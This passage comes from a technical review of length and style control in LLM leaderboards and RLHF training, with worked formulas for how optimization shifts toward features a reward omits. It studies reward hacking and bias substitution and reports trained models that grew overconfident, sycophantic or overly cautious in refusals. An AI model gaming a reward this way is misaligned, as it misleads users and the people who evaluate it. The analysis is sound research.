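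The effect of style also depends on the question. Arena's voters preferred very negative answers to negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to "roast" them. A user who asks for an explanation may welcome length that would annoy someone looking up a date. Suppose one extra unit of length adds 0.6 to the log-odds for explanations and 0.2 for simple lookups, and half the questions are of each type. A single pooled weight would be about 0.4. If two models have equally good content, but one writes an extra unit only in explanations and the other only in lookups, their average lengths are the same, so the control subtracts 0.2 from each. The true average effects of length are 0.3 and 0.1, which leaves the first model 0.1 too high and the second 0.1 too low, a gap of about 35 Elo points.

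### Too little variation within a model

AlpacaEval fits a separate length coefficient for each model, so the regression has no equal-length comparison for a model that always writes 500 characters more than the baseline. A large model term with no length effect fits the verdicts exactly as well as a small model term with a large length effect. The penalty on the length coefficient favors the first fit, so the length advantage stays in the adjusted score.

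Some variation in length may not be enough for the regression to estimate the effect of length. Suppose the model's excess length averages 500 characters with a standard deviation of 100. The formula divides excess length by this standard deviation before applying tanh, so the input to tanh is between 3 and 7 for most comparisons. Over that range tanh runs from 0.995 to almost exactly 1, so the length term in the regression barely varies. Arena's pooled weight avoids this problem because it also uses data from other models.

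Variation also helps little if length and quality change together. Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme case by keeping the GPT-4 answers that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length, and cutting all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Without a penalty, the regression attributed the losses to shortness and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The penalty lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. The length-balanced win rate did much worse, rising by 40.8 points, while dividing by a function of length added only 3.6 points.

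A model can also produce this pattern without cheating if it answers some questions fully and refuses others in one sentence. Its short answers will tend to lose and its long answers will tend to win. The regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of refusing, so the LC win rate may partly discount the losses caused by refusals.

### Is length a confounder or a mediator?

These problems all concern how well the regression removes the effect of length, but researchers also interpret that effect differently. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Li and colleagues instead call length and formatting confounders, though they add that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". A confounder is a common cause of two things, just as hot weather increases both ice cream sales and pool deaths.

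The question can't be settled from the data, because the same regression serves both purposes and only the quantity it is supposed to estimate changes. If length is a mediator, the LC win rate estimates a controlled direct effect, which *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* defines as the average change in the outcome when the exposure changes and the mediator stays at a fixed level. Here the exposure is the model and the outcome is the verdict.

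This estimate requires that no unmeasured variable affects both the model and the verdict, or both length and the verdict. AlpacaEval meets the first condition fairly well because all the models answer the same questions. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* notes that the second condition usually fails because nobody assigns the mediator at random. Length is the mediator here, and evaluators don't assign it at random either.

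Li and colleagues give an example of the failure. On a reasoning question, an answer that works through the problem step by step is both longer and more likely to be good. The regression then attributes some of the benefit of reasoning to length. In a constructed case, a unit of reasoning adds 0.6 to the log-odds through better content, a unit of length adds 0.2 because the judge likes length, and answers are longer either because they contain more reasoning or because they contain padding. If the two sources vary equally and independently within models, the fitted length weight is $0.2+0.6\times0.5=0.5$. Compare two models with a third that reasons less than one of them and pads less than the other:

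| | One unit more reasoning | One unit more padding |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lead | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Amount removed by the length control | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Adjusted lead | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Lead due to substance | 0.6 | 0 |

The model that reasons more loses half of its real advantage. The padded model ends up 0.3 below a model with equally good content.

Calling length a confounder doesn't solve this, because the length weight would still combine the effects of reasoning and verbosity. Adding a variable for step-by-step reasoning would correct the length weight, but it would also remove the benefit of reasoning from the adjusted score, which is supposed to reward it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational, and they planned randomized trials. An experiment can vary length while keeping the content nearly constant. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025)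 constructs response pairs of this kind to train reward models, along with pairs that are similar in length but differ in content.

Showdown's control for loading time raises the same problem in real data. Scale AI found that extended thinking makes Claude models better on harder prompts but has little effect on easier ones. Because most Showdown prompts are fairly easy, the control may remove little real quality from the average score, but it probably undervalues thinking models for users with hard questions.

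Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) stress in *Not always towards the null* that whether an adjustment goes too far depends on the quantity being estimated. If a customer wants to know which model people prefer with its usual habits, length is part of the product, and the raw score is closer to the right answer. For that question, adjusting for a mediator such as length can move the estimate in any direction. In their simulated example, education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total, but appears to raise it by 13 points after an adjustment for smoking. More educated women smoke less, and the adjustment removes that benefit. Similarly, a terse model with excellent content will look better after length control than it does to users who dislike terse answers.

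Smit and colleagues also warn that adding a variable to the analysis can change odds ratios even if the variable is neither a confounder nor a mediator. Arena's ratings are on the log-odds scale, so a small part of any rating change after style control may come from this property of odds ratios.

### When length carries information

Over-control means removing real quality along with style because the two are correlated. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that length affects verdicts mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide quality into desirability (properties such as correctness and consistency) and information mass, which they measure by conditional entropy, roughly how much unpredictable content an answer contains given the question.

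Repeating GPT-4's answers three times over made the text longer without adding information, and the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the originals. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. These results suggest that this judge doesn't reward length for its own sake. But information mass doesn't measure usefulness. Answers full of broad, unrelated details had about the same information mass as ordinary answers, and the judge preferred the ordinary ones by a wide margin.

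Hu and colleagues also built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five sets of baseline answers in different length ranges, so that each answer meets a baseline answer of similar length. Human annotators judged GPT-4's answers under three prompts, against both the original baseline and the length-matched one:

| Prompt asks for | Raw win rate, model judge | LC win rate | Human win rate, original baseline | Human win rate, matched length |
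|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Detailed answers | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% |

The LC win rate estimates what would happen if the answers were of equal length. Hu and colleagues compare it with the human results on the original baseline, where the answers differed in length, and conclude that it is badly wrong. The last column is a fairer comparison. Against it, the LC win rate is 5.6 points too high for the concise answers, and 1.9 and 9.5 points too low for the two detailed sets. Over-control would produce this pattern. The evidence is limited to one model under three prompts, and GPT-4 wrote the matched baselines to fit a word range, which may have changed their quality.

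Dubois and colleagues' tests with prompts for brevity and detail are similarly ambiguous. The LC win rate of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was 21.6% with the brief prompt, 30.2% with no such instruction and 33.8% with the detailed one. Mixtral 8x7B stayed between 23.0% and 23.7%. The differences for GPT-4 could reflect length bias that the control missed or useful information that the brief answers left out. A perfect control would preserve differences due to useful information, so equal scores across prompts aren't always the right goal.

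Preference labels don't resolve this either. In the data that Zhao and colleagues used, the chosen answer was longer in 58% of pairs. Their ordinary reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the labels 80.7% of the time when the chosen answer was longer and 56.9% when the rejected one was. After they removed the fitted length effect, agreement was 73.6% and 65.7%, and overall agreement fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.8%. They interpret the drop in the first group as the model no longer using length as a shortcut. That is plausible, but some annotators may have chosen longer answers because they were more thorough, which Zhao and colleagues concede among their limitations.

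Removing the effect of length from the score is right when the extra text adds nothing the user wants, or when the evaluator wants to compare content at a fixed length. The case for adjusting for formatting can be even clearer, because formatting that a developer can fix with one line in the prompt is weak evidence of the model's ability. Scale AI noticed that o3 and o4-mini didn't consistently use markdown through the API, and controlling for markdown alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth.

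Adjusting for length is wrong when it removes credit for reasoning or detail that the question called for. The same leaderboard can include both needed and unneeded length, so some methods take the prompt into account. Zhao and colleagues describe one by Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) that analyzes the prompt and adjusts the reward accordingly. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, train a reward model to distinguish a preference for content from an explicit length requirement. If a user asks for 500 words, a 100-word answer fails part of the task, and a control that ignores its length would hide that.

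## Why does optimization move to features the control omits?

Training on an adjusted score can raise a feature the adjustment omits, such as confidence, more than training on the raw score would. A simple model of training shows when this happens.

### The feature-shift formula

Let $f$ be a list of an answer's numerical features, such as length and confidence, and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r = w^\top f$. A weight of 0.5 on confidence means that one more unit of confidence adds 0.5 points. Suppose also that the features of the reference policy's answers follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. The diagonal of $S$ contains each feature's variance, and the other entries measure how the features vary together. As before, $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability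 by $e^{r/\beta}$. The features of its answers therefore have a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (f-m)^\top S^{-1}(f-m) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,w^\top f\Big)$$

Completing the square turns this, up to a constant factor, into a Gaussian density with the same covariance $S$ and a new mean. The mean moves by

$$\Delta = \frac{S\,w}{\beta}, \qquad\text{or, for one feature,}\qquad \Delta_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(S_{jj}w_j + \sum_{k\neq j} S_{jk}w_k\Big)$$

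Lamparth and colleagues build their analysis of bias substitution on this result. A feature moves because the reward favors it (the first term) and because it tends to accompany other features that the reward favors (the second). The optimization pressure, measured by the KL divergence from the reference policy, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta = \frac{w^\top S\,w}{2\beta^2}$$

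The numerator is the variance of the reward across the reference policy's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit of KL divergence is the nat.

Real features aren't Gaussian and real rewards aren't exactly linear, but under weak optimization pressure the formula is still approximately right for any distribution, because a feature's average at first moves in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Under strong pressure, the covariances change as the policy moves. In either case, $S$ describes the reference policy's answers, and the audit distribution may have different correlations.

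### Removing the reward for length

In the following constructed cases, length has a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5. Each feature is measured in units of its own standard deviation, so the diagonal entries of $S$ are 1. The control sets the weight on length to zero and changes nothing else.

If length and confidence are uncorrelated, the variance of the reward before the control is $1^2+0.5^2=1.25$. A divergence of 1 nat then requires $\beta=\sqrt{1.25/2}\approx0.79$, so length rises by $1/0.79\approx1.26$ and confidence by $0.5/0.79\approx0.63$. With the control, the variance is only 0.25, and the same divergence requires $\beta\approx0.35$. Length doesn't change, and confidence rises by $0.5/0.35\approx1.41$. The reward for confidence is the same as before, but all of the divergence now comes from raising confidence.

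This result assumes a fixed divergence budget. If the developer had instead kept $\beta$ at 0.79, confidence would have risen by 0.63 in both runs, and the control would only have reduced the divergence from 1 nat to 0.2. But a fixed budget is realistic, because developers may train until the policy reaches a chosen divergence, or lower $\beta$ when a new reward produces too little change. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a common stabilizing step, dividing rewards by their standard deviation in each batch, also changes the effective penalty. In the Gaussian model, this step makes the divergence $1/(2\beta^2)$ whatever the weights are, so fixing the penalty also fixes the budget.

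Suppose that $\beta=1$ and that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.3 under the reference policy, as they might if the extra words in longer answers express doubts and exceptions. Without the control, confidence rises by $0.5-0.3\times1=0.2$. With the control, it rises by 0.5. There is no budget here, and total pressure falls from 0.475 to 0.125 nats. Confidence rises more because the control removes the reward for length, which also favored doubts and exceptions.

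An overly strong length penalty makes this worse. If it changes the weight on length from 1 to −1, confidence rises by $0.5+0.3=0.8$. Lamparth and colleagues expected such a link in practice because a length penalty discourages hedging, and their GRPO runs did produce more confident answers.

**A correlation of +0.3, with $\beta=1$.** If longer answers tend to be more confident, confidence rises by $0.5+0.3=0.8$ before the control and by only 0.5 with it. Here a control for length also restrains confidence, although nobody included confidence in it. The table shows how much confidence rises under each assumption:

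| Correlation between length and confidence | $\beta=1$, no control | $\beta=1$, with control | 1 nat, no control | 1 nat, with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| +0.3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.41 |

With two features and a fixed budget of 1 nat, confidence always ends at 1.41, the largest rise the budget allows. With more features, the remaining rewards share the budget, and an omitted feature that rose mainly because it was correlated with length can still fall.

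In these cases, the control removes exactly the weight on length. By the earlier formula for omitted features, a regression on length alone would instead remove $1+0.5\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence. If the evaluator fits this regression to the reference policy's own answers, average length doesn't change, so a developer who checked only length would think the control worked perfectly. But confidence still rises, by 1.35 instead of 1.41 at $\rho=\pm0.3$ and 1 nat.

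### When is the shift bias substitution?

A larger rise in confidence is bias substitution only if quality doesn't improve, so the model must include quality as a third feature with its own weight. At a fixed penalty $\beta$, removing a weight of 1 on length changes the shift in quality by $-S_{LQ}/\beta$, where $S_{LQ}$ is the covariance of length and quality in the reference policy's answers. If longer answers tend to be better, removing the reward for length makes average quality lower than it would have been with that reward.

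Suppose that confidence and quality each have a weight of 0.5 and are uncorrelated, while length has a correlation of −0.3 with confidence and +0.2 with quality. At $\beta=1$, the control produces bias substitution by raising the shift in confidence from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowering the shift in quality from 0.7 to 0.5. With a budget of 1 nat instead, the control raises both shifts, confidence from 0.24 to 1.0 and quality from 0.84 to 1.0. Users then gain only if the extra quality outweighs the harm from the extra confidence.

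With a fixed penalty, substitution occurs only if the reward for length had been suppressing an omitted feature and the control doesn't improve quality. With a fixed budget, it requires only that most of the optimization pressure freed by the control go to rewarded features that users don't value.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any change in an untargeted bias, including a decrease. In one of their simulations of harmful substitution, the two biases have a correlation of 0.5, and the mitigation reduces the second bias by 0.16 and quality by 0.09. Most people would call that over-control. The simulations are still a useful test of the formula, because they estimate the reward from 100,000 simulated preferences and add a term that curves upward with the first bias. The measured changes matched the predictions to within 0.001. The curvature made the shifts 25% larger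 but didn't change their direction.

### How much pressure does best-of-N apply?

Best-of-N sampling has no penalty to set, but its pressure has a simple formula. Let $u$ be an answer's percentile by reward among the reference policy's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. One random answer has a uniform density over $u$, while the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. If ties are negligible, the divergence between the two is

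$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=16$ this is $2.77-0.94\approx1.84$ nats. It is 0.64 nats for $N=4$ and 5.9 nats for $N=1{,}000$, so optimization pressure grows slowly with the number of samples.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model gives only two answers, each with probability 1/2, the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats, however large $N$ is. The error is at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. For $N=16$ that is $480\,\delta$, which is tiny for answers several paragraphs long but not for yes-or-no answers.

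The formula depends on $N$ but not on the reward, so best-of-N applies nearly the same amount of optimization whatever the reward is. Removing length from the score redirects that optimization to other features without reducing it. In the uncorrelated case above, best-of-16 raises confidence by 0.79 without the control and by 1.77 with it. Both figures come from the expected maximum of 16 standard normal draws, which is 1.77, and their ratio is the same as in the 1-nat case.

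The two methods agree because they are closely related. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-N Sampling*, best-of-N is essentially equivalent to RLHF with a transformed reward that keeps the order of the answers. In the density $Nu^{N-1}$, the transformed reward is $\ln u$, and $N-1$ takes the place of $1/\beta$.

### Proxies that omit something valuable

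The Gaussian model shows where the policy moves but not how bad the result can get. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this question for any proxy (a stand-in for the true goal) that omits some of what people value. In its model, the world has several valuable attributes, and limited resources prevent all of them from increasing forever. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes, so an optimizer can improve it by giving up some of the others for even a small gain in the ones it includes.

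One of their examples is a recommendation system. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, but the proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. In a constructed run, revenue and engagement start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total value of 18.8. Optimizing the proxy at first raises the total, which peaks at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. If optimization continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each, but the total falls to 14.1.

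The general theorem says that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any level one cares to name. It needs several assumptions:

- Utility, the proxy and the resource constraint are continuous. Utility and the constraint increase strictly with every attribute, and the proxy with every attribute it includes.
- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a compact set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable.
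- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The optimizer pushes the proxy all the way to its upper limit.

The third assumption makes a large difference. If diversity and well-being could not fall below 4 in the constructed run, full optimization would end with a total of 19.7, still better than the start. The fourth assumption fails in ordinary RLHF, because the KL penalty stops the policy at a finite distance from where it started. The theorem therefore shows what can go wrong when optimization is taken to its limit, but it doesn't predict what a given training run will do.

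The theorem also concerns a different kind of omission, where the proxy ignores attributes that users value, such as an honest statement of doubt. Style control omits features that the judge rewards and users don't need, such as confidence. The two are linked when increasing one reduces the other. In the houseplant example, the writer of the warm answer could make it sound more certain by dropping any hint that the diagnosis might be wrong. But the raw score is also an incomplete proxy, so the theorem is no reason to prefer it to an adjusted score.

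Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under certain conditions, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility close enough to the starting point. The proxy must include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the optimizer must never sacrifice an omitted attribute for nothing. The proof also assumes smooth functions and diminishing returns. Further from the starting point, different attributes may matter most, so the designer has to update the proxy or stop optimizing.

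### Paying for only part of the work

Economists described the same movement of effort decades earlier. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach the basic skills on the test. In the model, an agent divides effort among tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The agent increases effort on each task until the cost of a little more effort equals the extra pay for it.

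An employer can therefore encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. The second method works if the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other harder for the agent. Cutting the pay for one then increases effort on the other. If the tasks are complements, the cut reduces effort on both.

The feature-shift formula has the same structure. Choosing the best shift $\Delta$ means maximizing

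$$w^\top\Delta-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta^\top S^{-1}\Delta$$

Here the weights correspond to pay, the shifts to effort, and the KL penalty to the cost of effort. Length and confidence are substitutes if their correlation is negative and complements if it is positive. This is why the sign of the correlation mattered in the fixed-penalty cases.

The analogy has limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom's agent bears a personal cost of effort and dislikes risk, so part of their theory concerns how much uncertain pay a worker should have to accept. That part does not apply to a language model in training. Their employer also knows the agent's costs and chooses the best contract, whereas a developer usually knows neither $S$ nor the weights on omitted features. One of their main conclusions is that a fixed wage can be best when an important task cannot be measured, because people do some good work without extra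 pay. A constant reward provides no training signal for a language model, so the equivalent advice would be not to train on the score at all.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI. They assume that a trained model acts as if it divided a fixed amount of effort among dimensions of quality, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the developer's true goals. If $\lambda$ is the influence of the evaluation, $r_i$ the weight of dimension $i$ in the reward and $w_i$ its true value, the distortion index is

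$$D_i=\lambda\frac{r_i}{w_i}+(1-\lambda)$$

and an unevaluated dimension gets only $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.8$, a dimension that counts three times as much in the reward as it should has an index of 2.6, and an unevaluated one has 0.2. Wang and Huang prove that the model puts too little effort into unevaluated dimensions. They add that correlations soften the effect, since effort on reasoning, for example, can improve both accuracy and coherence.

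They call this result inevitable, but "too little" is relative to the ideal division of effort, so the proof doesn't show that training makes answers worse than they were before. Every dimension in the model also has some positive value to the developer, so the model doesn't cover pure padding.

### When should a control hold?

Style control helps optimization improve quality when every omitted feature that raises the score also raises quality. If quality replaces confidence in the first worked case, the arithmetic stays the same, and a budget of 1 nat improves quality by 0.63 without the control and by 1.41 with it. This is the best argument for style control in training, and it holds if users share the judge's remaining preferences.

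**When the omitted features are hard to change.** In the Gaussian model, a feature is hard to change if it varies little among the reference policy's answers. Suppose that confidence and correctness both have a weight of 0.5 and are uncorrelated, but confidence has a standard deviation of 1 and correctness only 0.2, because the model usually gets the same questions right or wrong. At $\beta=1$, confidence rises by 0.5 and correctness by 0.02. Surface features are usually easier to change. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that optimization favors them because they are easier to produce than better reasoning. A control that covers the easy features and omits only the hard ones should therefore stay effective longer.

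Even a rare feature can distort a score if optimization is strong enough. If one answer in a thousand contains a flattering phrase that adds 0.5 points, then at $\beta=0.1$ the phrase's odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, and it appears in 13% of answers. At $\beta=0.05$ it appears in 96%.

**When the pressure is weak.** A small excess of confidence may do almost no harm, while a large one misleads people. In another constructed case, the adjusted score gives quality and confidence a weight of 0.5 each, and the two are uncorrelated. Users gain one point per unit of quality but lose half the square of any shift in confidence. The change in true value is then

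$$\frac{0.5}{\beta}-\frac{0.125}{\beta^2}$$

The first term dominates under weak pressure and the second under strong pressure. True value peaks at 1 nat, roughly the pressure of best-of-6, and returns to its starting level at 4 nats, or about best-of-150. If the weight on confidence were 1 instead of 0.5, the peak would come at 0.16 nats, less than the formula gives for best-of-2. In both cases the adjusted score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer can't tell from the score alone when to stop.

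## What happens when models are trained against adjusted rewards?

In the most direct experiment so far, a length penalty shortened a model's answers, but the model also became overconfident and got more factual questions wrong. However, the penalty was stronger than an ordinary style control, and brevity itself may have caused some of these problems.

### A length penalty in GRPO

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens, and a fixed reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored them. GRPO then maximized the adjusted reward

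$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The penalty strength $\lambda$ was 0, 4 or 8, so in the strictest runs every 100 tokens cost eight points. There were four runs of 600 steps at each strength, each with a different random seed.

Lamparth and colleagues then tested the models on tasks outside the training data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, answered with a single letter. TriviaQA asks short factual questions that the model answers in its own words. For 1,000 of these questions, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so at 0.5 confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart. In the sycophancy test, a user casts doubt on the model's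 answers, and the score is the share of correct answers that the model replaces with wrong ones.

| | Original model | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
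| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. At $\lambda=8$, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4, while MMLU accuracy stayed the same and sycophancy showed no clear trend. The size of the TriviaQA drop is uncertain because the accuracy interval runs from 0.29 to 0.52, but that whole interval is below the one for the runs without a penalty.

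RLHF could change a model's confidence even without a length penalty, so the runs at $\lambda=0$ serve as a control. They used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps as the runs at $\lambda=8$, and their accuracy and confidence stayed close to the original model's. The changes at $\lambda=8$ therefore come from adding the penalty.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points at $\lambda=8$. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4. The model's stated confidence also became less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones, which lowered the AUROC. Raising confidence by the same amount on every question would not have changed it.

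### Was the penalty too strong?

Lamparth and colleagues set the length penalty by hand, whereas the regressions behind AlpacaEval and Arena estimate the effect of length. At $\lambda=8$ the penalty was probably too strong. Answers became 22 tokens shorter than the original model's, so training seems to have rewarded brevity instead of only removing the reward for length.

The runs at $\lambda=4$ are closer to a neutral control, with answers only 4 tokens shorter than the original model's. Compared with the runs without a penalty, accuracy was 4 points lower and confidence 2 points higher, but the intervals overlap. Lamparth and colleagues think this is the same effect as at $\lambda=8$, but too small to establish with four seeds. That is plausible because accuracy falls and confidence rises with each increase in the penalty. But the data would also fit harm that begins only when the penalty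 overshoots. If longer answers are less confident, the feature-shift formula predicts some rise in confidence under a neutral control and a larger rise under an excessive one.

### Could brevity alone explain the result?

According to Lamparth and colleagues, the reward model gives confident answers higher scores, and the length penalty redirected optimization toward confidence. They cite other research showing that reward models give lower scores to hedged but correct answers. A simpler explanation is that hedges add length, so a model trained with a length penalty might drop them even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's scores.

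Brevity can also remove useful content. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which Bu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of reducing reward models' preference for length. Both more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. If the same happened in the GRPO runs, the fall in accuracy would be due to over-control rather than bias substitution.

The test results are weak evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because a TriviaQA answer is usually a name, a date or a short phrase, which leaves little content to cut. But training for brevity could still have changed how the model arrives at an answer, or made it give incomplete ones. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the penalized models declined to answer more often, though they consider it unlikely.

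Runs that use the length penalty without the reward model could help separate the explanations. If accuracy fell and confidence rose just as much in those runs, the result could be explained without the reward model's tendency to score confident answers higher. It would also help to check whether the reward model gives higher scores to the more confident of two equally long answers from the trained policy. The existing test measured the probabilities the model gave for trivia answers, but the reward model scored ordinary chat answers, where the model's tone may not match those probabilities.

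Under either explanation, the result for a developer is the same. Average length moved in the intended direction and multiple-choice accuracy held up, but the model got worse at writing its own answers to questions.

### Other outcomes of length control

The feature that changes can vary between setups. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Miao and colleagues, who used a fixed length penalty with a different reward model on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The penalized models' win rate, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. The remaining problem was overly cautious refusals, nearly the opposite of overconfidence. Miao and colleagues showed examples of these refusals but didn't measure them against unpenalized runs, so the penalty may not have caused them.

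A correlation between features also doesn't guarantee a shift. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged every poster at fault. Answers that sided with the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjustment for the model and the post. The feature-shift formula therefore predicts that a length penalty will make such answers more common, unless other rewards counteract it. Sycophancy didn't clearly rise in the GRPO runs, but the test there measured a different kind of sycophancy, how often the model abandoned correct answers. The original model already abandoned 65% of them, which left less room for an increase.

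*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for Group Relative Reward Rescaling. Ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with a model judge, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With the new method, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But these results alone don't rule out bias substitution, since the judge may also reward confidence or warmth.

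### Training pairs of equal length

Researchers can also control style in the training data, for example by making the two answers in every preference pair about equally long. DPO on such pairs can still change the length of a model's answers. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, the independent researcher Dongwu Qian trained a Chinese model with 0.6 billion parameters this way, and its answers became much shorter.

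Qian wanted to remove the formulaic phrases (such as "not… but rather"), piled-up connectives and repetition that Chinese readers recognize as "AI flavor". The model wrote eight essays for each of 32 prompts, which asked for about 300 characters. A judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, compared pairs of essays on the same prompt, and Qian used the pairs on which it gave the same verdict whichever essay came first. The judge chose the shorter essay in 68% of these pairs.

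| Training | Median length in characters | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 237 | – |
| 89 pairs | 151 | 83% |
| 240 pairs | 75 | not tested |
| 90 pairs that differ by at most 30 characters | 121 | not tested |
| 240 pairs, plus direct training on the chosen essays | 156 | 77% |

Balancing length across the whole dataset didn't prevent the shortening, because DPO learns from the difference within each pair. Matching each pair to within 30 characters didn't prevent it either. The paper reports that run's length as 170 characters in the text and 121 in the table, both far below the starting 237.

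Qian's explanation is that the judge prefers a colloquial style and that colloquial essays tend to be shorter. The feature-shift formula predicts this effect. With each feature measured in its own standard deviations, suppose length has a weight of zero, colloquial style has a weight of 0.5, and their correlation under the reference policy is −0.3. At $\beta=1$, length then falls by $0.3\times0.5=0.15$ standard deviations. Matching the pairs can remove the reward for brevity, but the model's colloquial essays are still shorter, so a control can fail even on the feature it targets.

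The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Even when the two essays in a pair were within 30 characters of each other in length, the judge chose the shorter one 62% of the time, so the matched data may still have contained a direct preference for brevity. The experiment also used one small model, one type of essay and only 90 matched pairs. The win rates come from 24 comparisons on eight prompts, and the 95% interval for the 83% win rate runs from 71% to 94%. The same judge labeled the training data and decided these comparisons. Human readers might disagree with it, and Qian's human tests were too small to show whether they do.

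Two of Qian's earlier attempts used rewards made from measurable features of the text. One reward compared the rhythm and pitch of a synthesized reading with those of human texts. Choosing essays by this reward reduced their average distance from the human texts, by the reward's own measure, from 2.28 to 1.71. But in 16 blind comparisons, human raters preferred the selected essays 8 times, and the judge preferred them 9 times. A test of that size can detect only a strong preference, of about 85% or more, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

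The other reward combined 18 features, such as sentence patterns and repetition, with weights fitted to the judge's choices. On new prompts, the highest-scoring essays beat the lowest-scoring ones 62.5% of the time, with an interval from 39% to 84%. The judge's explanations mentioned coherence and factual correctness, which none of the 18 features measured.

### Which internal features does preference tuning strengthen?

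Measuring a model's answers can reveal only the changes that someone thought to measure. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues, 2025) instead examines the model's internal activity, using sparse autoencoders to break it into thousands of features. Many of these features respond to a recognizable kind of text, such as a list or a passage about honesty.

They used two versions of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained a small adapter that strengthens or weakens these features at one layer. They trained it on UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO that already includes a simple form of length control because it divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length.

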